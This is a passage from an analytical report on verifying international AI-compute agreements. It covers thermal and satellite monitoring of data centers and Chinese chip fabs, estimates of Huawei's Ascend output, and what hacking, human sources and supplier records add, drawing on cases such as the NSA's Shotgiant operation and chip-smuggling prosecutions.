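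The best-documented cases involve gas turbines, which are much hotter than computers. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group opposing xAI's turbines in Memphis, commissioned a flight with a thermal camera. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. Without the images, xAI could have said that most of the turbines were spares.

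A second case involved the turbines that power Colossus 2 from across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In late January 2026 the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone there and found 15 turbines running without state permits, as it reported in *'A different set of rules'*. State regulators said the turbines didn't need permits because they were on trailers. According to Gillies, in *Inside the reporting*, Floodlight's reporter had three experts study the images before settling on "at least 15", and obtained emails confirming that 27 unpermitted turbines were on the site. Public records showed that 18 of them had run at some point since November. The counts of 15 and 18 are consistent, since a thermal image captures one moment and the records cover months.

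Airspace limits kept the drone too low over a nearby park, so it took off from a resident's backyard across the street. A foreign monitor could not count on that kind of access in China.

The evidence is thinner for data halls. In a satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, warm rooftop chillers and transformers distinguished the working parts of the site from the dormant ones, according to SatVu's description, reported by Pultarova (2025) in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. HotSat-1 probably took the image in 2023, about two years before SatVu released it. HotSat-2 recorded heat at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the government announced production there, according to Tarre (2026) in *SatVu reveals refinery activity in first HotSat-2 images*. However, refineries are much easier targets than chillers because they burn fuel.

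The clearest thermal test of an AI data center comes from SynMax, which sells such tests. On March 9, 2026, it flew a thermal drone over a site in Vineland, New Jersey, where industry data listed the first 50-megawatt building as operational since October 2025. The rooftop cooling equipment was all in place, but every unit was cold, according to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026). An optical image would have wrongly suggested that the building was running. SynMax also used a thermal drone at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to confirm that two buildings were running, which the operator had already reported.

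SynMax has a commercial interest in finding delays. A Financial Times story based on its satellite data said that large American projects, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The published pictures of cold equipment at Vineland make the finding there easier to trust, although a cold roof on one winter day can't rule out a small test load.

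### Equipment in view, load out of sight

The equipment that brings power to a data center is mostly easy to photograph, but the current flowing through it is another matter.

| Evidence | What an observer can learn from above | What takes records or access to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Route, and a rough voltage from the towers and insulators | Current, and who else uses the line |
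| Substation | Number and size of transformers, and whether they are warm | Power delivered to each customer |
| On-site turbines | Number, and which ones are hot | Output and hours of operation |
| Consumption over time | Nothing direct | Meter readings |

A new power line limits how much power can be delivered through it. In a three-phase line, the standard kind, power is roughly 1.73 times voltage times current. At 1,000 amperes, a 220-kilovolt line can carry about 380 megawatts and a 110-kilovolt line about 190. Actual use may be far below the limit because of spare capacity. A warm transformer shows that power is flowing, but its temperature is a poor measure of how much. Part of its heat is constant, and the rest grows with the square of the current, so halving the load cuts that part to a quarter.

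Analysts have drawn conclusions from visible equipment that the equipment alone can't support. Epoch AI judged that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors were operating at one xAI site based on Elon Musk's posts and on turbines that looked connected and had little construction around them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Thermal images could have shown whether the turbines were running, but not whether 110,000 GB200s were.

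Electricity meter readings would reveal much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the signature of a computing site as a high, continuous load that varies little between day and night, whereas the load of most commercial buildings follows working hours. Readings taken every second might help distinguish training from other work. Thousands of chips in one training run compute and pause together, so their power draw can jump by megawatts within seconds. The draw of a service answering many customers is smoother and tends to follow the users' day. Operators can flatten the jumps with batteries or dummy calculations, and a monthly bill wouldn't show them.

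Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that power monitoring is a weak tool against an unwilling state because it requires the utility's cooperation. They add that an operator can avoid the utility by generating its own electricity. This keeps the power use out of the utility's records, but burning fuel on site makes the site hotter. A simple gas turbine turns only about 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so powering a 100-megawatt data center this way releases nearly 190 megawatts of extra heat at the turbines. That heat comes out at several hundred degrees, and metal at 500°C radiates about 50 times as much per square meter as ground at 15°C. The reporter at Southaven compared the exhaust stacks to "giant burning candles". A state that wanted to keep a site off its own grid records would do better with a hydroelectric or nuclear plant, which can supply a new customer without burning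 any extra fuel in a turbine.

### Other places that run all night

A flat load doesn't identify an AI data center, because many other electricity customers have flat loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten name aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip fabs and large hospital campuses. Cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges have the same pattern on a smaller scale. Ordinary data centers, which may hold no AI chips, also have flat loads.

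Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers because they are also buildings full of processors that run continuously and need heavy cooling. In 2024, the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The largest drew up to 500 megawatts. Pultarova puts Riot Platforms' mine at Rockdale at 700 megawatts, which would rank it among the world's biggest AI data centers by power alone. In a thermal image, its chillers and substations look like those of an AI data center.

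Bitcoin mines usually lack the rows of backup generators that data centers keep, because a miner loses only a little income in a power cut. This difference is visible from above. Some Texas miners also shut down when electricity is scarce and expensive, an interruption that a company serving AI customers would rarely accept, but these gaps in load are visible only in meter data. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so an unidentified computing site there should be less likely to be a mine, although some mining continued after the ban.

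Heavy industry is easier to tell apart from a data center in images. A smelter has long halls, stockpiles and rail links, and its heat comes from molten metal. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining images with evidence of heat and electricity use, since a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 50 megawatts all night deserves a closer look. This works poorly if someone installs chips inside a smelter, because smelting would already explain the heat and electricity use.

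### What the two grids publish

The United States publishes a lot of data about its grid but little about individual customers. The EIA releases hourly electricity demand for each balancing authority, the organization that matches supply and demand in one region. Researchers can combine this with other sources. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) estimated the footprint of 2,132 American data centers, about 78 percent of the total, across 52 such regions for the year to August 2024. Regional demand can't be broken down by customer, and utilities generally keep meter readings confidential. Figures for single sites become public in other ways, such as through the Memphis utility's statements about xAI.

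China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly figures for national electricity use by broad sector. State-owned grid companies hold the readings for each site, so a foreign agency that wanted to know how much power the data centers at Horinger use would need a source inside the grid company or access to its computers.

National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a site like Horinger. China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of over 1,100 gigawatts. If Horinger's three running buildings use their full 170 megawatts of IT power, and cooling and losses add 40 percent, the site draws about 240 megawatts. That is roughly 0.02 percent of the national average, and a single hot week changes national demand by far more.

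## How much can an outsider learn about a chip fab?

Chip fabs run day and night, as data centers do, but a monitor has far fewer of them to watch. The Component Club (2025), an electronics industry website, counted 44 wafer fabs operating in China in 2025, including 25 advanced plants for 30-centimeter wafers, and more than 30 others under construction. Only some of these can make AI processors, so an agency with good satellites could photograph every candidate many times a year. Counting the chips they produce is much harder. An outsider can measure a fab's buildings and supplies, but the number of working AI chips also depends on facts that only the operator knows.

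### Around the cleanroom

The main part of a fab is the cleanroom, a hall with heavily filtered air that houses the chipmaking machines. The machines use a lot of electricity, purified water and gases such as nitrogen, which many fabs make on site by separating air. The plants that supply these are outdoors or in separate buildings.

| Feature | What an image shows | What an analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|
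| Main building | Large block with few windows and many exhaust stacks | Upper limit on cleanroom floor area |
| Substation | Transformers and steel frames, sometimes indoors | Rough upper limit on power |
| Gas plant | Tall, narrow columns and storage tanks | Whether the fab is ready to run, and its rough scale |
| Water treatment | Tanks, basins and pipes | Rough scale |
| Enclosed bridge | Covered link between two buildings | Wafers may pass between plants that look separate |

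To estimate a fab's capacity from its floor area, an analyst needs a fab of known capacity for comparison. If that fab uses 2 square meters of cleanroom for every wafer it starts in a month, a rival's 50,000-square-meter hall could start about 25,000 wafers a month. But SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits in fewer steps. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and found signs that SMIC had used quadruple patterning on its finest wiring layer. Taiwan's TSMC uses double patterning for that layer on a comparable process. The extra steps need extra machines, and if those took up 30 percent more floor per wafer, the same hall would start only about 19,000 wafers a month.

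As with data centers, occasional satellite images are enough to follow a fab's construction. According to CFi.CN's *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026), a Chinese brokerage used images from China's Jilin-1 satellites to check fabs that the American memory maker Micron was building in Idaho, New York, Singapore and Japan. Progress at all four sites roughly matched what Micron had announced. The brokerage was making a case for companies that build cleanrooms, so it had a reason to report fast construction, but a new concrete frame is hard to misread. The next stage is harder to follow because workers fit out the cleanroom and install the machines under a finished roof.

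A finished building doesn't prove that a fab makes chips. Hongxin Semiconductor in Wuhan, a $19 billion project launched in 2017 to make advanced chips, collapsed by 2021 without producing a wafer, according to The Component Club. An analyst who estimated its output from its planned floor area would have credited China with capacity that never existed. Warm exhaust, vapor from cooling towers and regular gas deliveries would help distinguish a working fab from an empty one, though they wouldn't show what it was making.

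Overhead images can also reveal links between plants that look separate on paper. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) shows two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an automated track that can carry wafers. One fab was on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, because it made advanced chips. The other could import American equipment because it declared that it made only older ones. Patel and colleagues also showed a cleanroom belonging to an unlisted company, Pengjin, across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. They concluded that the two companies share equipment. The images show that moving wafers or machines between the buildings would be easy, but they can't show that it happened.

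### Process, wafers and products

A fab's process generation determines how many transistors it can fit on a die. Names such as "7 nanometer" are labels for generations, like 4G and 5G for mobile networks, and no longer correspond to any physical dimension on the chip (Grunewald and Phenicie 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). SMIC's most advanced processes, N+2 and N+3, both belong to the 7-nanometer class.

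The roof of a fab looks much the same whichever process it runs. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, note that a lithography machine sold to China for older chips, ASML's NXT:1980, can also make 7-nanometer ones. A fab could therefore switch generations without changing its outline. Processes also spread between companies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, which would give a monitor more fabs to suspect without any new construction. Extreme-ultraviolet machines would allow a bigger jump, but the only known Chinese example is a secret prototype in Shenzhen, which became public through press reports.

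Well-informed outsiders also differ by more than a factor of two in their estimates of how many wafers Chinese fabs start. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues gave 45,000 a month as a conservative figure for SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025. Two months into 2026, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that put China's entire output of such wafers below 20,000, evidently also per month. Part of the gap may exist because the first figure is for capacity and the second is for actual output.

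Huawei's phone processors and its Ascend chips have both come from SMIC's advanced lines, so an analyst also has to estimate how Huawei divides its wafers between them. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that Ascend received a fairly low share, since small phone dies are easier to make and commercially more attractive. They said this could change quickly, because other Chinese phone makers buy their processors from TSMC and Huawei could cut some of its own phone production.

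### What yield does to the count

Yield can change a fab's output several times over without any outward sign. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Each Ascend 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, and about 80 such dies fit on a wafer. Suppose a fab starts 2,000 wafers a month for the 910C, or 24,000 a year, and that assembly never fails:

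| Yield | One fatal defect per | Good dies per wafer | 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.5 cm² | 12 | 144,000 |
| 30% | 5.5 cm² | 24 | 288,000 |
| 60% | 13 cm² | 48 | 576,000 |

With the same building, wafers and electricity, a fab makes four times as many working chips at a 60 percent yield as at 15 percent. The difference is 432,000 chips a year, or about 330,000 H100-equivalents, which is four times Cottier and Bye's central estimate for Horinger. Real fabs produce more usable chips than the formula predicts, because defects cluster and because a maker can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest. An outsider also has to guess how many more.

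In May 2025 the Japanese bank Mizuho put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at around 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Huawei and SMIC don't publish their yields. If an analyst also doesn't know how many wafers SMIC makes or what share goes to Ascend, the uncertainties multiply. With 20,000 wafers a month, a 5 percent share for the 910C and a 15 percent yield, SMIC would make enough dies for 72,000 chips a year. With 45,000 wafers, a 20 percent share and a 60 percent yield, it would make enough for about 2.6 million. Neither extreme is likely, but a photograph of the fab would be consistent with both.

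The operator can also raise its yield by redesigning the chip. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. About 143 of those dies fit on a wafer, and 48 percent of them would work at the defect density used for the 30 percent row. A wafer would then produce about 35 finished chips instead of 12. Each 950 does less arithmetic than a 910C, so the wafer's total computing power would rise by only about 90 percent.

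That gain depends on the newer N+3 process having as few defects as the older one, and would disappear if N+3 had nearly twice as many. Experts disagree about how well N+3 suits AI chips. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes chips, expected yields on large AI chips to be too low for N+3 to be viable. Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's 950 on N+3, and estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million 950s in 2026. Both could be right if China accepts yields that a commercial chipmaker would not.

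### Three plants in Guanlan

The best-known satellite study of Chinese fabs appeared in the Financial Times in May 2025. Images from the American company Planet Labs showed three large plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters, where construction had begun in 2022. According to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper also relied on site visits and people close to the manufacturers. It reported that Huawei ran one plant and had begun making 7-nanometer processors for phones and AI there. SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure, which makes memory, ran the other two. SiCarrier began as a spin-off from a Huawei laboratory, according to TrendForce.

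The pictures date the plants well, showing that three factories went up within about three years. The construction was visible early enough for a monitor to have asked questions before production began. All the information about the operators and the products came from people, and others soon disagreed with it. Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* reports that industry sources told South Korean media the plant the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. The Korean outlet The Elec concluded from its own analysis of satellite images that SwaySure ran three fabs, one of them reportedly using only SiCarrier's equipment.

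The disagreement matters for a compute agreement because SwaySure makes memory. The plant's buildings look the same whether it makes processors or memory, but only processor production would add to the supply of Ascend dies. Memory production might one day ease a memory shortage.

Tsai and Li describe a much larger network, in which Huawei directly or indirectly controls seven chip companies with 11 fabs. Most of the companies belong to local governments, and none of them publicly acknowledges a link to Huawei. The evidence is mainly what insiders told Korean reporters, supported by earlier reporting on Huawei's investments. It is hard to accept the Korean reports' claim that at least five of the fabs had processes more advanced than 7 nanometers, because a year later Ahmad and Wagner still described SMIC's N+3, a 7-nanometer process, as the most advanced in China.

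### Taking the chips apart

Analysts can identify a chip's maker and manufacturing process by buying a finished chip and examining it. They open the package, photograph the dies, X-ray the memory and cut thin slices to examine under an electron microscope. They then compare the spacing of the transistors and wires with that of chips of known origin. Markings on the memory can identify its supplier and sometimes its date.

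Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor shows how much outsiders can learn about a fab from its chips. In December 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor with an improved process, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Ahmad and Wagner later measured about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process achieves. Some phones with the processor contained memory from Samsung, and others used memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. One CXMT package was marked week 45 of 2025, so Chinese memory of that type was reaching Huawei's phones by that November.

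TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had analyzed Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip, a year after analyzing its predecessor, the 910B. In October it reported that several 910C samples contained processor dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). US export controls barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei had nevertheless obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Monitoring only fabs in China would not have detected these dies.

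A teardown can't show how many more parts Huawei has, or when it obtained an undated one. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die matched one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, and that it had stopped making and selling such chips since then. The finding could therefore reflect a stockpile, continued smuggling of older dies, or both. The teardown also doesn't show that SMIC can't make the chip. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), cited the teardown in a letter to the Commerce Department and doubted that China could produce the 910C at scale, "or even at all". A few samples with Taiwanese dies are weak evidence for that, since Huawei may have used its better dies first. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs in 2025, though they thought Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all.

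Outsiders also need to get a chip before they can tear it down. Ascend chips take longer to reach a laboratory than phones do, because they go to data centers while phones are sold in shops. A state that made chips in a secret fab for a secret data center would have no reason to let outsiders have one.

### How many Ascends?

Outsiders can't observe yield or product mix, so they estimate Huawei's output from several kinds of evidence, and their estimates differ widely. Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress on June 12, 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* gives the exact wording as production capacity "at or below 200,000". Mizuho had forecast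 700,000 the month before. In September, Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

Estimates for 2026 vary as much. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend models, according to a Bloomberg story cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Moolenaar's December 2025 letter quoted a press report that the White House had decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China partly because it expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of the 910C alone in 2026.

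| Estimate | Period | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 2025 | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | Capacity of 200,000 or less |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Huawei's reported plan, September 2025 | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies in all |
| White House, as reported December 2025 | 2026 | Capacity of "a few million" 910Cs |
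| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million, including 430,000 910Cs |
| Cottier and Bye, November 2026 | All sales to March 2026 | 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A 910C uses two dies and a 910B uses one, so 1.6 million dies would make 600,000 910Cs and 400,000 single-die chips, or one million chips in total. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, leaving out those with TSMC dies or imported memory.

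Arithmetic supports that reading. At a 30 percent yield, 200,000 910Cs would take about 1,400 wafers a month, or 3 to 7 percent of advanced capacity, depending on which of the two earlier estimates is used. SMIC's processor lines could have made more than that, but China's memory makers probably could not have kept up, because they were only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory in 2025. A total below 200,000 for chips made entirely in China and an overall total near 800,000 could therefore both be correct. In its public statement, the Commerce Department didn't explain which total it meant.

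Policy may also have influenced which figures officials chose to publicize. A low figure in June made export controls look effective, and a high one in December supported the argument that the US should sell H200s to China because Huawei was catching up. The figures cover different years, but output would have to grow at least tenfold in a single year to account for the difference. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the H200 decision. The public record doesn't show whether the range is so wide because the US government doesn't know Huawei's output, or because intelligence agencies have a good estimate and officials cite whatever number suits them.

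The private estimates have similar totals, but they are not fully independent and they disagree about the mix of chips. Epoch AI compiles other analysts' numbers and gave the most weight to SemiAnalysis, the firm behind Patel and colleagues' estimate, so its 800,000 for 2025 doesn't confirm their 805,000. Bernstein, another research firm, estimated 700,000 for that year, split evenly between the 910B and 910C. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100 and a 910B to about 0.35, so Bernstein's mix comes to about 390,000 H100-equivalents and SemiAnalysis's to about 550,000. Bernstein's figure falls outside Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the year, 450,000 to 620,000, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

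Epoch's cumulative figures are the most useful for a compute agreement, which would have to cover the whole stock of chips. With the same conversion factors, 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs equal about 900,000 H100s. The figures are also weak evidence of how Huawei used its foreign parts. Epoch's earlier yearly figures add up to 650,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, which would leave about 257,000 for the first three months of 2026. Unless Epoch has since revised the earlier years, Huawei sold about 60% as many 910Cs in that quarter as the 430,000 Epoch expected for all of 2026.

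Company accounts can be far more precise than any of this. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips whose shares trade in Shanghai, disclosed that it produced 127,673 chips and sold 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI worked out from Cambricon's revenue by product that about 110,000 of those sold were its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Huawei isn't publicly traded and publishes no such count. If an agreement required each party's chipmakers to report production as Cambricon does, monitors would have a number to check, although a state that meant to cheat could falsify the accounts.

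### Memory and packaging

A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips, so a monitor can also look beyond the processor fabs. High-bandwidth memory has been the scarcest part. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that CXMT has expanded to three 30-centimeter wafer fabs in Beijing and Hefei and plans plants in Shanghai with two to three times the capacity of Hefei. Satellites can follow that construction. However, CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory, and an analyst would struggle to tell how many of its wafers go to the high-bandwidth kind, because a production line that switched would look much the same from outside. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will go from using 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026.

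Counting memory can also mislead if a chip designer switches to a different type. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory, because CXMT's supply would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They judged slower types of memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then built one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, with memory that was probably a slower type. Epoch AI expects that version to account for half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. A monitor who treated high-bandwidth memory as a firm limit would have missed those 750,000 chips.

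Advanced packaging plants are worth watching too, because processor dies from several fabs may pass through them, though they also package chips for other uses. *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* (Li, 2026) reports that SJ Semiconductor began building a 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) plant in Shanghai's Lingang area in July 2026 to package chips for AI and data centers.

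Equipment imports can also point a monitor toward a region. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) found that China's purchases of chipmaking machines were growing more slowly and concentrating in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. But the machines may move again after they arrive, and Chinese-made ones never appear in customs data.

Outsiders have learned more about memory itself from trade records. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China, 7 million of them in the month between when the US announced new controls in December 2024 and when they took effect. They also reported that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, later supplied China with non-functional chips that carried the same kind of memory. After SemiAnalysis exposed this, the two companies' revenue fell back to normal, and Patel and colleagues inferred that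 the trade had stopped.

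## What do interception, hacking and human sources add?

Managers at SMIC and Huawei know what share of last month's Ascend dies worked, how many wafers went to each product and who bought the finished chips. Satellites can't photograph any of this, so a rival state can learn it only by intercepting messages, breaking into computers or finding someone who will talk.

Even when intercepted messages are encrypted, the pattern of who contacts whom, and from where, can be revealing. Hacking targets stored files, such as production reports and invoices. Human sources can report things that nobody has written down, such as the real purpose of a building.

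| What a monitor wants to know | What pictures give | What inside records or people could give |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Nothing | Test results for finished wafers |
| Chips produced | A very wide range | Production and shipping records |
| Customers | Nothing | Contracts, invoices, customer lists |
| Purpose of a site | Sometimes the type of building | Project plans, or an account from someone who works there |
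| Intentions | Nothing direct | Leaders' discussions and orders |

A single fact from inside a fab can greatly narrow an estimate. The earlier estimate of SMIC's possible Ascend 910C output ran from 72,000 to about 2.6 million chips a year, a 36-fold range. A reliable report that the yield was 30 percent would narrow this to between 144,000 and 1.3 million, a ninefold range. If the source also knew what share of the wafers went to the 910C, only the uncertainty about total wafers would remain, a factor of 2.25. But the report would go out of date as yields improved, so the source would have to keep reporting.

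### The operation against Huawei

The fullest public record of this kind of access concerns Huawei. In March 2014 journalists used documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to describe an American operation code-named Shotgiant. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) traces the program to 2007 and reports that by 2010 the agency had found a way into Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) puts the start in early 2009.

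According to Der Spiegel, the NSA copied a list of 1,400 Huawei customers, training material for engineers and the source code of some products. Huawei sent all its employees' email through one office in Shenzhen, so the agency could read a large share of the company's mail from January 2009 onward, including messages from chief executive Ren Zhengfei and chairwoman Sun Yafang.

A list like this from the owner of Colossus 1 would have shown outside analysts who was using the site. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, so it had none to sell in 2010. Similar access today would probably expose Ascend orders, delivery addresses and yield reports, but this is an inference. No public evidence shows whether the NSA still has any access to Huawei, and the company has had more than 12 years to fix the weaknesses that the leak exposed.

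One of the operation's goals was to find links between Huawei and the Chinese military. Sanger and Perlroth wrote that the documents don't settle whether Huawei is an independent company or a front. According to one document, the agency had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it", and analysts feared that they were missing many of Ren's communications. Language models can now translate and search millions of emails, so the volume is probably less of a problem than it was in 2010. Analysts still can't search messages they never collected, and they can't learn from email about an arrangement that nobody mentions there.

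According to a 2013 document that Sanger and Perlroth cite, the NSA had broken into two of China's biggest mobile networks and could track important military units. In principle, the same access could show engineers gathering at an unmarked site. Huawei now restricts phone use for teams on its more sensitive chip work, apparently to guard against this.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025, in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, that Chinese scientists had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Only the Dutch company ASML had mastered the technology, and it has never sold such a machine to a customer in China. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

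The team had completed the machine in early 2025, most of a year before the public heard of it. The government program behind it was six years old. The prototype was probably already running in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology. American or Dutch intelligence may have known about it earlier, but neither government has said so publicly.

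To keep the project secret, its managers gave recruits identity cards in false names, and one engineer from ASML found former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Huawei isolated its chip teams from one another, so few employees knew the scope of the work. Staff on these teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week. Thousands of engineers across the country took part, but most could have revealed only a small part of the project.

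The project also left public traces. A team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on extreme-ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. A state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Huawei's recruiters had been approaching ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. An analyst could have concluded from these that China was trying to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, but not that one was already producing light. Reuters learned that from two people with knowledge of the project, and other sources supported parts of their account.

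Despite the secrecy, a monitor who first read about the Shenzhen machine in the press would still have had years to prepare for the chips it might make, because a prototype is a long way from a production line. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers sold the first chips made with its EUV machines in 2019. Beijing wanted working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the machine had still made none as of August 2026. Two months later, a Shanghai start-up publicly showed its own 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put that source three to five years from mass production, which fits the insiders' date of about 2030.

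### Whistleblowers and suppliers

A recruited agent works secretly for a foreign service, while a whistleblower comes forward, perhaps out of conscience or for a reward. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways of checking an AI agreement, all of which rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people. They counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google DeepMind for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers.

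If each of 287 insiders had a 0.5 percent chance of telling an outsider in any year, independently of the others, the secret would have about a 24 percent chance of lasting the year. With 30 insiders, the chance would be 86 percent. The 86 percent figure is probably too low, because real insiders don't act independently and a state that kept a team small would also choose its most loyal people. Baker and colleagues also warn that projects will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. This is already happening, since AI writes most of the leading labs' code.

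Baker and colleagues want employees to meet the other side's verifiers regularly in person, which requires the suspected state's consent. Without that consent, a monitor has to wait for someone to risk coming forward alone. That is dangerous inside China, but much of the trade in smuggled chips passes through other countries, where freight agents and warehouse staff risk less. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports. The money would come from penalties on violators, as IAPS's *Issue Brief* explains. The US Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

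Suppliers can also be sources, because they see orders before anything ships. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. The server maker thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on an email about the compliance review, and noted that one person copied on it ran a company based in China. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. According to The Daily Signal, the criminal complaint credits Nvidia and Supermicro with tipping off federal law enforcement.

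Suppliers know less about their goods once they are resold. Reuters found that the Shenzhen team bought parts of older ASML machines on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that China's flagship domestic lithography machine contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, Zeiss and ASML have records that could help trace how the lenses got there.

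Suppliers also have a commercial interest in trusting their customers, and sometimes their own employees are the smugglers. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of a server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker with diverting servers to China. Epoch AI identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and repackaged them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, reused some of them for a US Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between boxes.

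The defendants are presumed innocent, but if the allegations are true, inspectors who counted boxes would have overstated the computing power in Southeast Asia and understated China's by the same amount. Security cameras in the warehouse recorded the men preparing the replicas.

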